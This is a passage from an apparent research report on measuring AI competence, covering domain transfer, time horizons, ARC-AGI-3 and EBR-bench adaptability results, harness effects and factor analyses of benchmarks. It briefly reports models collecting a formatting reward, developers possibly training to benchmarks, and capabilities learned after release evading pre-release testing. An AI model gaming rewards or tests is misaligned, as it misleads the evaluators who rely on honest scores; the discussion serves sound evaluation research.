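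Both groups suggest that the fields where a model improves easily are those it saw a lot of in its original training. If so, the new training may mostly bring out mathematical ability that was already there, and logic problems may do that as well as any other problems. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which even random or deliberately wrong rewards raised mathematics scores. The effect was often strong in Qwen models, which nearly all the experiments in this section use. To show that skill in logic helps with mathematics, researchers would need to find that logic training raises mathematics scores more than training on random rewards does.

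Transfer also depends on the order of training, even with the same model and datasets. Yang and colleagues found that a model trained on mathematics and then science scored 2.5 points higher in science than one trained on science alone. When they trained on science first, the later mathematics training lowered the science score by 12.9 points.

Transfer also depends on the training method. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of a 14-billion-parameter model on the same mathematics problems in different ways. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on a programming test from 29.7% to 40.6%. Training it to imitate another model's worked solutions lowered that score to 21.9% and its instruction-following score from 69.2% to 42.3%. A competence profile with a single entry for transfer would omit the training method,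 which readers need to interpret that entry.

### Learning how to answer

Some apparent transfer is only a model learning to present its answers properly. GPQA, the science test Yang and colleagues used, has four options per question, so guessing would score 25%. Before mathematics training, the model scored about 10%, probably because it often failed to give an answer that the marking program could read. After training it scored 19.6%, still worse than guessing, so the 9-point gain is poor evidence that the model learned any science.

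In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment that helps to separate real transfer from learning to follow the required format. They gave the same mathematics training to a raw version of a model and to an "instruct" version already trained to follow instructions. On logic-grid puzzles, the raw version rose from 0.3% to 21.5% while the instruct version fell from 31.5% to 29.7%, so the raw version's gain may have come largely from learning the format. On knights-and-knaves puzzles, which require working out who is lying, both versions improved, the instruct version from 10.1% to 25.0%. This suggests that some real transfer may remain once format is no longer an obstacle.

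The measured effect of the mathematics training on programming depended heavily on the test. The training raised the raw model's score on HumanEval from 70% to 82% but lowered its score on MBPP from 65% to 39%, though both tests are sets of short programming problems.

*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes a model trained to find counterexamples to mathematical claims, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. Its score on MATH-500, a general mathematics test, rose from 13% to 55% after imitation and to 65% after reinforcement learning. The original model did badly largely because it didn't use the required answer template, which it learned during imitation. The 10-point gain from reinforcement learning is therefore better evidence of transfer than the 42-point gain from imitation.

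*REASONING GYM* (2025) reports that training on games raised algebra scores by 21.8% and scores on a category called cognition by 13.1%. However, the models remained poor at the games, so it is unclear how much skill they had to carry over. They also learned early in training to collect a small reward for correct formatting.

Summary numbers can obscure these effects. Huan and colleagues define a Transferability Index as the average percentage gain on other tests divided by the average percentage gain in mathematics. One of their imitation-trained models has an index of 742%, while their reinforcement-trained model has about 80%. The imitation-trained model gained an average of only 18% in mathematics and 134% on the four other reasoning tests. Nearly all of that 134% comes from a single planning test, where its score rose from 10.7 to 69.3. The model got worse on two of the other three tests.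 The reinforcement-trained model improved on all four, but its index is lower because it gained much more in mathematics.

### Agents trained in one environment

The evidence for transfer is weaker when models have to act over many steps. Xi and colleagues trained each agent in one of five text environments and tested it in all five. The environments were WebShop, ALFWorld, question answering with a search engine, a Minecraft-like crafting game, and grid-world navigation. Averaged over the five training environments, the 7-billion-parameter agents gained 41 points in the environment where they trained and 3.4 points in the others. For 3-billion-parameter agents, the gains were 51 and 3.3 points.

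Some individual effects were large despite these small averages. Training the larger model on search questions raised its WebShop score by 18 points and lowered its ALFWorld score by 10. Training it in the grid world lowered its WebShop score from 29% to 10%. The five environments differ in the commands they accept and in what the agent sees, so a failure may reflect unfamiliar commands as much as missing skill. *Gym-V* (2026) also found that transfer between multi-step visual games was limited and sometimes negative. Its measure of transfer counts gains but ignores losses, so training that helps in one game and harms three others can still get a positive score.

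Liu and colleagues looked for the features of an environment that produce transfer. In their preliminary experiments, agents got worse in unfamiliar environments as they improved in the one they trained in. Performance elsewhere held up best after training in Sokoban and SciWorld, which give the agent a lot of information and require relatively complex plans. With only four environments, this correlation could easily be a coincidence. But they also added irrelevant details to what the agent saw during training, and this consistently improved performance in other environments. They therefore have experimental support for their explanation about information, but only the correlation for the one about planning.

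All these experiments use fairly small models and narrow training. Larger models might transfer more, and training on many fields at once might teach more general skills than training on any one of them. The experiments show that an agent can make huge gains in one environment with almost no benefit elsewhere, but not how often this happens in the most capable models.

### Time horizons in different fields

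Published studies of leading models compare performance across fields without varying the training. In July 2025, METR made such a comparison by converting scores on nine existing benchmarks into time horizons. In software, competition mathematics and science questions, the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. In visual computer use, where an agent operates websites and desktop programs, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates.

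The horizon lengths themselves are now out of date, but the spread is a more lasting finding because it shows that one model can have very different horizons depending on the work. A fifty-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, so at one doubling every four months, computer use was about two years behind. Progress was slower in driving, where the distance Tesla's self-driving software could cover without a driver taking over doubled only about every 20 months. That software is separate from the language models, so its slow progress doesn't show that their skills fail to transfer.

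Planning may explain little of the gap in computer use. The paper that introduced OSWorld, one of the benchmarks, examined 550 failures and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of them, often after the agent had written a detailed and correct plan. But horizons were also short on WebArena, where agents could read the structure of a web page as text. The size of the gap is also uncertain. Where METR had only an overall score for a benchmark, it had to assume how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, which it warns can cause large errors.

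Video length barely predicted success at video understanding. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating from this, METR estimated that the model would stay above 50% until videos were more than 1,000 minutes long. That horizon can't be meaningfully compared with one for software, because a question about a long video may concern only a few moments in it. A person can also skip through a video, so its length isn't a good measure of human working time.

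We would expect similar growth in software and computer use if skill in one carried over to the other, but also if developers trained separately on both, as in Epoch AI's "contingent" world. To choose between these explanations, METR would need to compare a model trained on software but not computer use with one trained on both.

### Domain scores from the Epoch Capabilities Index

Computing the ECI separately for each field shows unevenness more directly. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes estimated for the general index and re-estimates each model's capability from its scores in one field, such as mathematics or software engineering, provided the model has taken at least two benchmarks in that field. A model with a Math ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with a general ECI of 160. The general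 index contains almost no cybersecurity tests, so for that field Epoch AI adds 34 cyber benchmarks and refits the scale.

These scores can't show whether fields improve at the same rate. Suppose the general ECI of new models rises by 10 points a year, while their log-odds of success rise by 0.5 a year on software benchmarks and by 1.0 on mathematics benchmarks. The general fit allows only one capability per model, so it can account for the difference only through the slopes, which come out as 0.05 for software and 0.10 for mathematics. When Epoch AI uses those slopes to compute the separate scores, the software score rises by 0.5/0.05 = 10 points and the mathematics score by 1.0/0.10 = 10 points, even though mathematics improved twice as fast in log-odds.

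The scores can still show that one developer's models are unusual. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (May 2026) found that Anthropic's models scored higher in software than their general ECI implies, and lower in mathematics. The software advantage appeared in most generations of Claude. The mathematics gap may be closing, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had a Math ECI within one point of their general ECI.

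Claude's weakness in mathematics relative to other models doesn't show that Anthropic's work on software failed to carry over. Claude might have been weaker still without that work, in which case some skill did transfer, but too little to close the gap. Claude could also have fallen behind merely because its competitors trained harder on mathematics.

### Negative correlations from a dozen models

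*APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve models' scores on general benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and short programming problems with their scores on agent benchmarks, in which models fixed software, used a command line or handled customer requests. Most of the correlations were negative. Six models that scored between 86 and 88 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, differed by up to 30 points on SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software repairs.

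If this were true of models in general, a general score would be misleading about agentic ability. But a small set of similar models can produce negative correlations even when the underlying relationship is strongly positive. Suppose the correlation across all models is 0.73, and a sample covers only a fifth of the usual spread in general scores. If the scatter around the trend stays the same, the expected correlation in the sample is

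0.2 × 0.73 / √(1 − 0.73² + 0.2² × 0.73²) = 0.21.

With twelve models, chance alone would then make the measured correlation negative about a quarter of the time. Many of Qin and colleagues' comparisons had fewer than twelve because developers hadn't published every score. The comparisons also share models, so an unlucky sample would make many correlations negative at once.

The choice of models could push the correlations down further. Researchers seldom include models that are weak at everything, and including them would make the positive trend visible. On two of the general benchmarks, most scores were between 80 and 90. The general scores also came from the raw versions of the models and the agent scores from the instruct versions, so the comparison includes whatever agent training each developer added in between. Zhu's larger comparison, which found strong positive correlations between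 general and agentic benchmarks, is better evidence about models as a whole.

Qin and colleagues built APTBench to measure agentic ability before that later training. It turns records of successful agent work into short questions, such as which of several plans an agent should follow next. Scores on these questions, even the ones drawn from web research, had a strong positive correlation with scores on SWE-bench Verified. The web research result suggests that research and software work draw on some of the same agentic ability. But the comparison included even fewer models, so it is hardly more reliable than the negative correlations.

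### Whether any published number measures transfer

None of these numbers measures transfer in leading commercial models. METR's horizons, the domain-specific ECIs and APTBench's correlations all describe how unevenly finished models perform across fields. Studies that predict results on a new test don't measure transfer either. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) estimated one ability for each model and another for each harness, then used them to predict success on held-out coding benchmarks. These predictions were more accurate than those based on each model's average success rate, so the ability estimates are useful for forecasting. But all the benchmarks involved coding, and the researchers didn't change what any model had learned.

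The single-field training experiments measure transfer, at least for small open models, once researchers separate it from format learning. Developers could run the same experiment on their most capable models. They would save a copy of the model, train the original on one field, and test both for hazardous abilities that the training didn't cover, such as network intrusion after training on ordinary programming. Training another copy with random rewards would show how much of any gain came from the programming itself. Until a developer publishes such a comparison, an entry labelled "domain transfer" in a leading model's profile can only measure breadth.

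## Environmental adaptability: performing in and learning from unfamiliar surroundings

Environmental adaptability is how well a model copes in a new field once it starts working there, as distinct from domain transfer, which is what it brings to that field from its training. People use "adaptability" for at least three abilities: keeping up performance when familiar conditions change, working out an unknown environment within one attempt, and improving over repeated attempts.

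### Three abilities with one name

Suppose a company tests three agents on stock-keeping software. Each agent first uses a program it knows, then the same program with renamed menus and a broken search function. It then does ten similar jobs in an unfamiliar program with no manual, keeping notes from one job to the next.

| | Familiar program | Same program, altered | Unfamiliar program, first job | Unfamiliar program, tenth job |
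|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent E | 90 | 87 | 20 | 20 |
| Agent F | 90 | 45 | 75 | 75 |
| Agent G | 90 | 45 | 20 | 75 |

Agent E copes with change but can't work out anything new. Agent F quickly understands the new program but gains nothing from practice, while agent G starts badly but learns. In a network attack, E would be the most dangerous if the defenders rearranged the network halfway through. F would be more dangerous on an unfamiliar system, and G if it could keep trying or rehearse on a copy. G is also a problem for testers because, as Epoch AI points out, it is harder to establish before release whether a system has a dangerous capability if it can learn that capability later.

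In *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues make a similar separation between robustness and learning. They would measure robustness by adding noise, distractions or broken components and plotting how performance declines. They would measure the rate, retention, transfer and interference of learning separately. For example, an agent might need ten jobs to reach a score of 80 on program X, and still score 70 a month later. If it then needs only six jobs to learn program Y, where a beginner needs ten, learning X has helped it learn Y. If its score on X has meanwhile dropped to 50, learning Y has interfered with X. Learning X first is still slower for an agent that only needs Y, because learning both takes 16 jobs and learning Y alone takes ten.

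All of these measurements depend on what the system knew at the start, as Bieger and colleagues make explicit in their notation. They thought no single test or standard battery of tests would be enough, and called for a theory of tasks that would let testers calculate how much two environments differ.

### Skill divided by what it cost to acquire

François Chollet, an AI researcher, proposed in 2019 that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, rather than its skill at any one time. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, builds a benchmark on this idea. Roughly, Chollet's definition takes the skill a system reaches over a range of tasks, gives more credit for unfamiliar tasks, and divides by its relevant prior knowledge and experience. If two players with the same background both win 80% of their games, one after ten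 hours of practice and the other after ten thousand, the first is more intelligent by this definition.

Nobody outside the company knows the divisor for a commercial language model, because the training data are secret. A model that solves a puzzle may have been trained on no similar puzzles or on a million of them. Even full disclosure wouldn't permit an exact calculation, because Chollet's formal version, like Legg and Hutter's formula, relies on Kolmogorov complexity, which is uncomputable.

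The foundation's benchmarks are designed to avoid the calculation by holding the divisor constant. They require only knowledge that nearly everyone has, such as that objects persist, that some things are inside others, and that some things pursue goals. Each task is meant to be new, so that players start with almost no relevant experience. ARC-AGI-3 measures the experience a player needs by counting its moves.

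### What ARC-AGI-3 hides, and how it keeps score

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. A player has up to five keys, an undo action and the ability to select a cell, and has to find out what each does. Players aren't told the rules or what counts as winning. An AI model is told only that it is playing a game and should try to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and later levels combine rules that the player learned in earlier ones. To check that two games were different enough, the designers tested whether a program that solved both could be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions.

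Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. So when the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means only that some people solved each one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's logs that the average tester scored 48%.

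A player's credit for completing a level is

(h / a)²,

where a is the player's number of actions and h is the number used by a fairly good human, such as the third-best of five who finished the level. Matching h earns full credit, twice as many actions earn 25%, and ten times as many earn 1%. Using fewer actions than h earns a small, capped bonus. Later levels count more, so in a five-level game the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. An agent that completed the first three levels with twice the human number of actions would score (1 + 2 + 3) × 0.25 / 15, or 10%, although it had finished 60% of the levels. Only actions in the game count, so a model can reason for as long as it likes between moves.

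*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification to Solve* (2026) explains that a player can use one action to restart the current level but can't return to a completed one. The benchmark therefore mostly measures the second ability, working out an unknown environment in one attempt.

The foundation published 25 games as a demonstration. It uses 55 semi-private games to test commercial models through the companies' own servers, so there is a small risk that the games leak, and it reserves another 55 for its competition. Scores on the public games mean little, and to show this the foundation released a program that gets 100% on all of them by replaying human moves.

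### From 0.5% to 62.7% in less than six months

In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of any leading model on the semi-private games, at 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Over the same months, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by only about 9 points.

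In the index's formula, ARC-AGI, an earlier benchmark in the series, has a slope of 0.21. At that slope, a 9-point rise adds 0.21 × 9 = 1.9 to the log-odds, which would lift a score of 0.5% to about 3%. Going from 0.5% to 62.7% requires adding 5.8 to the log-odds, which would need a slope of about 0.65, roughly three times ARC-AGI's.

Part of the steepness comes from the scoring. A player has to finish each level to reach the next, and the later ones count more. Suppose an agent solves each level it reaches with probability p, using as many actions as a person. Its expected score on a five-level game is

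(p + 2p² + 3p³ + 4p⁴ + 5p⁵) / 15.

This gives 0.5% when p is 7%, 30% when p is 70%, and 63% when p is 88%. On these assumptions, the score doubles between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, but the chance of solving a level rises much less, from 70% to 88%. The rise in that chance from March to July is still large, from 7% to 70%.

The squared penalty for extra actions doesn't explain that rise either. The foundation stops an agent on a level once it has used five times the median number of actions humans take, and finishing at that limit would still earn about 4%. A model that finished every level near the limit would have scored about 4% in March, so the models must have been failing to finish most levels. ARC Prize also reports an almost binary pattern in leading models, which now generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game's rules.

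Targeted training is a more serious possibility, because the earlier benchmarks show signs of it. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, the prompt gave the puzzles as numbers and didn't mention the benchmark's name or its colours. The model still referred to the right colours in its reasoning, which suggests that its training data included a good deal of ARC material. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could go further, by having a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. Developers could do much the same with games. ARC Prize's report on GPT-6 Astra describes how the model plays but not how OpenAI trained it.

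The remaining possibility is that models gained a separate ability. A sudden rise on one benchmark can't establish this, because a single general ability would produce the same result if the benchmark's tasks were all of similar difficulty and the models happened to reach that level in 2026. Gains on unrelated tests of unfamiliar environments would be better evidence, especially in models whose general scores had hardly changed. According to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page that summarises one researcher's reports, models that could barely beat the card game Slay the Spire a few months earlier were winning more than 90% of games at its easiest setting by October, and up to 20% at its hardest. But people have written a lot about how to play Slay the Spire, so it may not be an unfamiliar environment for the models.

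It is also unclear whether the benchmark mainly tests adaptation. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (November 2026) contends that performance depends on perception, not planning. If so, some of the rise may come from models getting better at reading shapes in a grid of numbers. The foundation had argued the opposite in its own paper, citing a variant of one game where Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% when researchers gave it a specially built harness without changing how it received the grid. This is good evidence about that game, but in another the same model scored 0.0% with and without the harness.

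### One model, two scores

ARC Prize reported on the same day that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on the same games.

In ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model carries forward only the visible notes it writes. OpenAI says the official harness discarded an earlier OpenAI model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again at each move. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, keeps private reasoning between moves and replaces a long history with a summary (compaction).

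| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Changing the harness made more difference than any change in reasoning effort. With the Provider Adapter, the model did better with reasoning turned off than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. Oddly, within the Standard harness, the model did much better with reasoning off than at low effort, possibly because a model that can't reason privately thinks more in its visible replies, which the harness keeps.

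The mismatch has already misled readers. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. In OpenAI's test on the public games, keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%.

Adaptability is hard to measure mainly because memory is part of the ability, and the harness supplies much of that memory. To work out an unfamiliar environment, a system has to remember what it has tried and what happened. A language model's weights normally stay fixed while it works, so anything it learns during a task has to be in the text or stored reasoning that the harness returns to it. It may therefore make no sense to ask how adaptable GPT-6 Astra is without naming the harness.

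ARC Prize defends the Standard harness because the harness treats every company's model alike, and because ARC Prize believes a future general intelligence should manage under those conditions. OpenAI replies that its settings are the ones it uses in its products. OpenAI's argument is stronger for judging danger, since an attacker would use the best harness available. A shared harness isn't entirely neutral either, because one that discards private reasoning penalises models trained to rely on it.

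The ranking of models may depend on the choice of harness. Strands Agents, which makes software for running agents, claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with its harness. That would put the model level with GPT-6 Astra, although it scores less than half as high as Astra in the Standard harness. But this is a company's claim about its own product, and the comparison may not be fair. *Schema* (2026) notes that the semi-private and private games aren't available for general academic use, so outside teams usually test on the easier public ones.

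A harness can also contain its designers' knowledge of the task. Researchers used three of the public games to develop the harness that raised Claude Opus 4.6 to 97.1%. Keeping a model's reasoning, by contrast, helps with any long task and adds no hints about the games. The boundary between model and harness also changes over time. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which began as a prompting technique and which OpenAI later built into its o1 model. The foundation expects the best general ideas from today's harnesses to be built into models too. If so, a "model" in two years will include components that testers now treat as separate.

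The harness also affects comparisons with people. Using the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The human testers had no notepad, while the model kept a precise record of positions, rules and plans in its own shorthand.

### Learning a board game by practice

Epoch AI built EBR-bench to measure the third ability, improvement over repeated attempts. Models play the opening part of Earthborne Rangers, a card-based board game about exploring a wilderness, which takes an experienced person two to four hours. Epoch chose the game because models are unlikely to have memorised something so obscure and because it needs little spatial reasoning. Unlike in ARC-AGI-3, players receive the full rulebook, a card database and a map, so the difficulty is in playing well. A player can achieve up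 to 21 objectives.

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) gave the first results. Models played 10 or 30 games, could take notes throughout, and knew that only the last fifth would count. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no improvement over 30 games, and all remained far below an expert who achieved 20 objectives. Newer models did better than those from a year earlier only because they started at a higher level.

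The models' play suggests why practice didn't help. An injury, called fatigue, removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. The expert lost about 0.6 cards a round to fatigue, which allows about 15 rounds a day. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each lost 2.1, which allows fewer than eight, and they didn't get better at avoiding it. They also explored little. Players can choose from 32 basic types of deck, and a player with a strong deck might achieve twice as much as one with a weak deck, yet each model used a single type in at least half of its practice games. When Epoch AI gave the models an experienced player's advice, they achieved only 2 to 3.5 more objectives. Epoch concluded that AI systems were still fairly limited by what they had trained on.

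That conclusion soon needed revising. At the end of July, Generality Labs, which Epoch had paid to audit the first version of the benchmark, objected that the memory arrangements held the models back. A few days earlier, Epoch had introduced a learning score, which is a model's best result in the last two of ten games minus its best result when it plays only two games. A model that achieves 16 objectives either way has a learning score of zero. In July the learning scores were zero or negative, but by October, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained 5 objectives from practice in one setting, and other leading models had gained 2 or 3.

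The harness also affected scores here, and no single setting would have been fair to both GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. When Epoch made the harness summarise earlier play sooner, GPT-5.5's score rose by 13.3 percentage points and Claude Fable 5's fell by 11.9.

GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which let it avoid much of the fatigue and travel. The best human player had used the same trick, and Epoch AI accepts that it was legitimate. Epoch banned the card in September because it wanted to measure learning across the whole game, not the discovery of "one weird trick". For a study of AI risk, the ban may remove the most informative behaviour, because an attacker who finds a single flaw that bypasses a network's defences doesn't need to be good at everything else.

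Thirteen people completed Epoch's human trials, and Epoch reports that leading models now perform above the median person on average and occasionally match the best. Results on both EBR-bench and ARC-AGI-3 therefore show that AI systems became much better at unfamiliar games during 2026, but they differ on how much ability is still missing. With a suitable harness, GPT-6 Astra has almost nothing left to gain on ARC-AGI-3, whereas ten rounds of practice on EBR-bench gain a system at most about a quarter of the objectives. A system could thus be excellent at working out a small, orderly world in one attempt and only fair at learning a long game by repetition. The difference might also arise because ARC-AGI-3 games are short, as people spent a median of 7.4 minutes on one. Neither benchmark changes the rules partway through a game, so neither measures the ability to adapt to such changes, which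 is what matters when defenders respond to an attack.

ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* reports more optimistic results on learning through practice. In long runs on realistic tasks, average performance followed an S-shaped curve (R² = 0.998), and the newest models' learning speed doubled about every three months. The close fit is less impressive than it looks because averaging across tasks smooths out the irregular progress on each one.

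### How a test of novelty wears out

All these tests depend on the surroundings being new to the system. A developer could train a model on 10,000 invented games with grids, keys and hidden goals. Before its first private ARC-AGI-3 game, the model would already have learned that in such games one object usually moves, others block it, and a shrinking bar counts the remaining moves. It would need fewer actions and score higher. By Chollet's definition, its intelligence may not have changed, because its experience has grown along with its skill. The score would then be evidence that the model is good at this kind of game, but much weaker evidence of how it would cope with an unfamiliar power station.

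*ARC-AGI-3* distinguishes training on particular games from training on that type of game in general. Keeping games private prevents only the first, so the ARC Prize Foundation also gave its private games different rules from the public ones. This seems to have had some effect, since one entrant in its competition told the foundation that results on the public games didn't reliably predict results on the private ones. The foundation also restricts its official results to general-purpose models that nobody has specially prepared for the benchmark, but it can't inspect a company's training data, so this rule depends partly on trust.

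Epoch relied on obscurity instead. In July it acknowledged that focused training would plausibly improve scores on Earthborne Rangers, but thought companies hadn't made such training a priority. An obscure game may lose that protection once a well-known benchmark uses it. Another approach is to test models on material released after their training data ends. OpenAI mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's training cutoff, but the sequel has a lot in common with the original.

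The last resort is to replace the test. ARC-AGI-1 remained useful from 2019 to 2024. ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, and just over five months later GPT-6 Astra had nearly saturated it with the Provider Adapter. The foundation says it always expected to need new versions, and is considering tests of open-ended innovation. Each replacement makes competence profiles harder to compare over time. A score of 60 on next year's adaptability test won't be comparable with 60 on this year's unless enough models take both, and by then some of them may have trained on the old one.

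## Whether profiles predict performance better than one score

Even a test that stops being useful within a year could be worth running if its scores improved predictions in the meantime. Researchers have mostly looked for such improvements by using some benchmarks to predict others. They build their profiles by extracting several abilities from the pattern of scores across many tests, or by having a language model rate what each question requires. Few of these profiles include planning horizon, transfer or adaptability, so the results are evidence about whether several numbers predict better than one, but only indirect evidence about whether these three abilities would.

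### A direct comparison on twelve benchmarks

Zhu made the most direct comparison, using results from Artificial Analysis's public ranking on 6 July 2026. Four of the twelve benchmarks stand in for paid work. GDPval compares models' professional work head to head, Terminal-Bench v2.1 tests command-line tasks, τ²-Bench tests tool use in helping a simulated customer, and τ³-Banking tests multi-step banking jobs. The other eight cover academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents and following instructions.

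Zhu set a threshold for each hypothesis before the analysis:

| Hypothesis | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One factor dominates | More than 50% of shared variance | 74.5%, met |
| That factor tracks release date | R² of at least 0.30 | 0.505, met |
| Adjusting for release date shrinks its share | By at least 15 points | 14.9 points, missed |
| The economic benchmarks form a factor of their own | Loadings of at least 0.40 on a factor that passes the test for chance | No such factor, missed |
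| Several factors predict economic scores better than one average | 95% interval for the gain excludes zero | 0.037 (0.019 to 0.055), met |

The near miss on release date is weak evidence because its 95% interval runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points. When Zhu kept only one version of each model, the drop was 24.1 points.

Using three factors instead of a plain average of the other benchmarks raised held-out R² from 0.771 to 0.808, which is a small gain in practical terms. On a benchmark where models' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the typical error would fall from 4.7 points to 4.3. A formula using only release timing and model scale already reached an R² of 0.459, so the plain average's gain over that formula was about eight times the three factors' gain over the average. The gain over the average was 0.021 with two factors and 0.059 with five.

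The size of the gain depends heavily on which single number represents general ability. Zhu also tried the first statistical factor alone, and its held-out R² was only 0.110. Compared with that score, the three factors would have seemed to add 0.70. Zhu reports that the data only weakly determine this factor's direction, which makes it a poor general score. A plain average is simpler and predicts performance much better.

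With methods based on decision trees, three factors made predictions worse, and by much more than they had improved them with linear formulas. They increased the squared error on all four economic benchmarks, by an average of 0.23 with one tree method and 0.18 with another. Tree methods divide the models into small groups and predict a value for each, and 96 models may be too few for that with three inputs. The linear formulas fitted better, so their result deserves more weight, but Zhu's plan didn't say in advance which type of method would decide the question.

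Two other problems weaken the plan as a safeguard against choosing an analysis after seeing the results. Zhu's computer recorded the plan 59 minutes before the data download, but Zhu made it public only afterwards. The plan also called for one entry per model, but the main analysis used several settings of some models. Zhu discloses both problems, and the gain is almost the same (0.038) with one entry per model.

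The result doesn't show that economic work needs a special ability. Using three factors also improved predictions for the other eight benchmarks, by an average of 0.048. When Zhu predicted GDPval, for example, the inputs included the other three economic benchmarks. Zhu did not run the stricter test of withholding all four at once and predicting them from academic tests alone.

A formula that is accurate on average can still be badly wrong about one model. The three factors predicted GDPval scores with an R² of 0.88, but a version of xAI's Grok 4.3 with reasoning turned off scored 1.14 standard deviations higher than predicted, more than three times the typical error. For safety testers, an error this large may matter more than a small improvement in average accuracy.

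### How a structural test and a predictive test can disagree

The economic benchmarks form no factor of their own, yet several factors help to predict them. These findings are compatible because the two tests require very different amounts of evidence.

In the structural test, Zhu kept a component only if its eigenvalue, the amount of variance it captures, was higher than 95% of those from random data of the same size. Each standardised benchmark contributes one unit of variance, so the eigenvalues for the twelve benchmarks add up to 12. The first eigenvalue was 9.53, against a cutoff of 1.79, and the second was 0.91, against a cutoff of 1.57, so Zhu kept only the first component.

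The structural test can miss a real ability. Suppose general ability accounts for 78% of the variance on each of twelve benchmarks, a second ability accounts for another 10% on four of them, and the rest is noise. With unlimited data, the first two eigenvalues would be 9.68 and 0.42. The test would miss the second ability because 0.42 is below the cutoff for random data. Testing more models wouldn't help, because that cutoff never falls below 1.

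A plain average of the other eleven benchmarks explains 81% of the variance in one of those four. Separate averages for the three related benchmarks and the remaining eight, weighted as well as possible, explain 85%. The second ability is real and useful for prediction, but too small to count as a factor. The gain of 4 percentage points is close to the one Zhu found.

A failed structural test is therefore only weak evidence that a profile won't improve predictions. If a profile does improve them, that still doesn't show which ability is responsible. In the example, the gain would be the same if the four benchmarks shared an answer format rather than a skill.

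Zhu also extracted three factors, although the structural test supported only one. All four economic benchmarks loaded most heavily on the same factor, as did Terminal-Bench Hard, another command-line test. This grouping resembles the agentic side of Epoch AI's "Claudiness". But a test of broad factual knowledge that penalises made-up answers also had a loading of 0.69 on that factor, higher than two of the economic benchmarks. "Agentic ability" may therefore be the wrong name for it. The factors were also strongly correlated, at about 0.7 for two of the three pairs.

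### Separating ability from model size

If every tenfold increase in model size raised scores by 15 points on every test, a sample of small and large models would show a strong general factor even if models of the same size had unrelated strengths. According to Kearns, leaving size out of a factor model leads to confusing size with ability. Methods based on scaling laws do use size to predict performance, but they do not account for errors in the benchmarks.

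Kearns combines factor models and scaling laws in a "structured capabilities model". It assumes that an AI model's size partly determines several capabilities, which in turn determine its benchmark scores, with some random error. On results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of AI models, the structured model fitted the data better than an ordinary factor model after a penalty for complexity. It also predicted scores on left-out tests more accurately than the scaling-law approach.

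Model size explained only part of the agreement between tests. According to Zhu, removing its effect in Kearns's data lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48. Test results therefore still have a good deal in common among models of equal size, but separate abilities could explain much more of the variation in scores than the raw correlation suggests.

This evidence is useful for deciding how to build a profile, but it doesn't establish whether a profile predicts performance better than one score. Kearns compared the method's predictions with those of another method that extracts capabilities from many benchmarks, not with a plain average. The left-out tests also all came from one collection, BIG-Bench Hard, so they were more like the tests the model was built on than, say, a month of office work would be. The method also requires each model's size, which most leading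 companies no longer publish, so Zhu used release date instead.

### Eight skills and a plain average

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found more abilities than Zhu did. They tested 60 models on 44 language tasks and extracted eight factors, which they call skills, including general language understanding, long-document comprehension, specialised knowledge and graduate-level reasoning. None corresponds to planning horizon or adaptability, because the tasks were mostly questions, summaries and short conversations.

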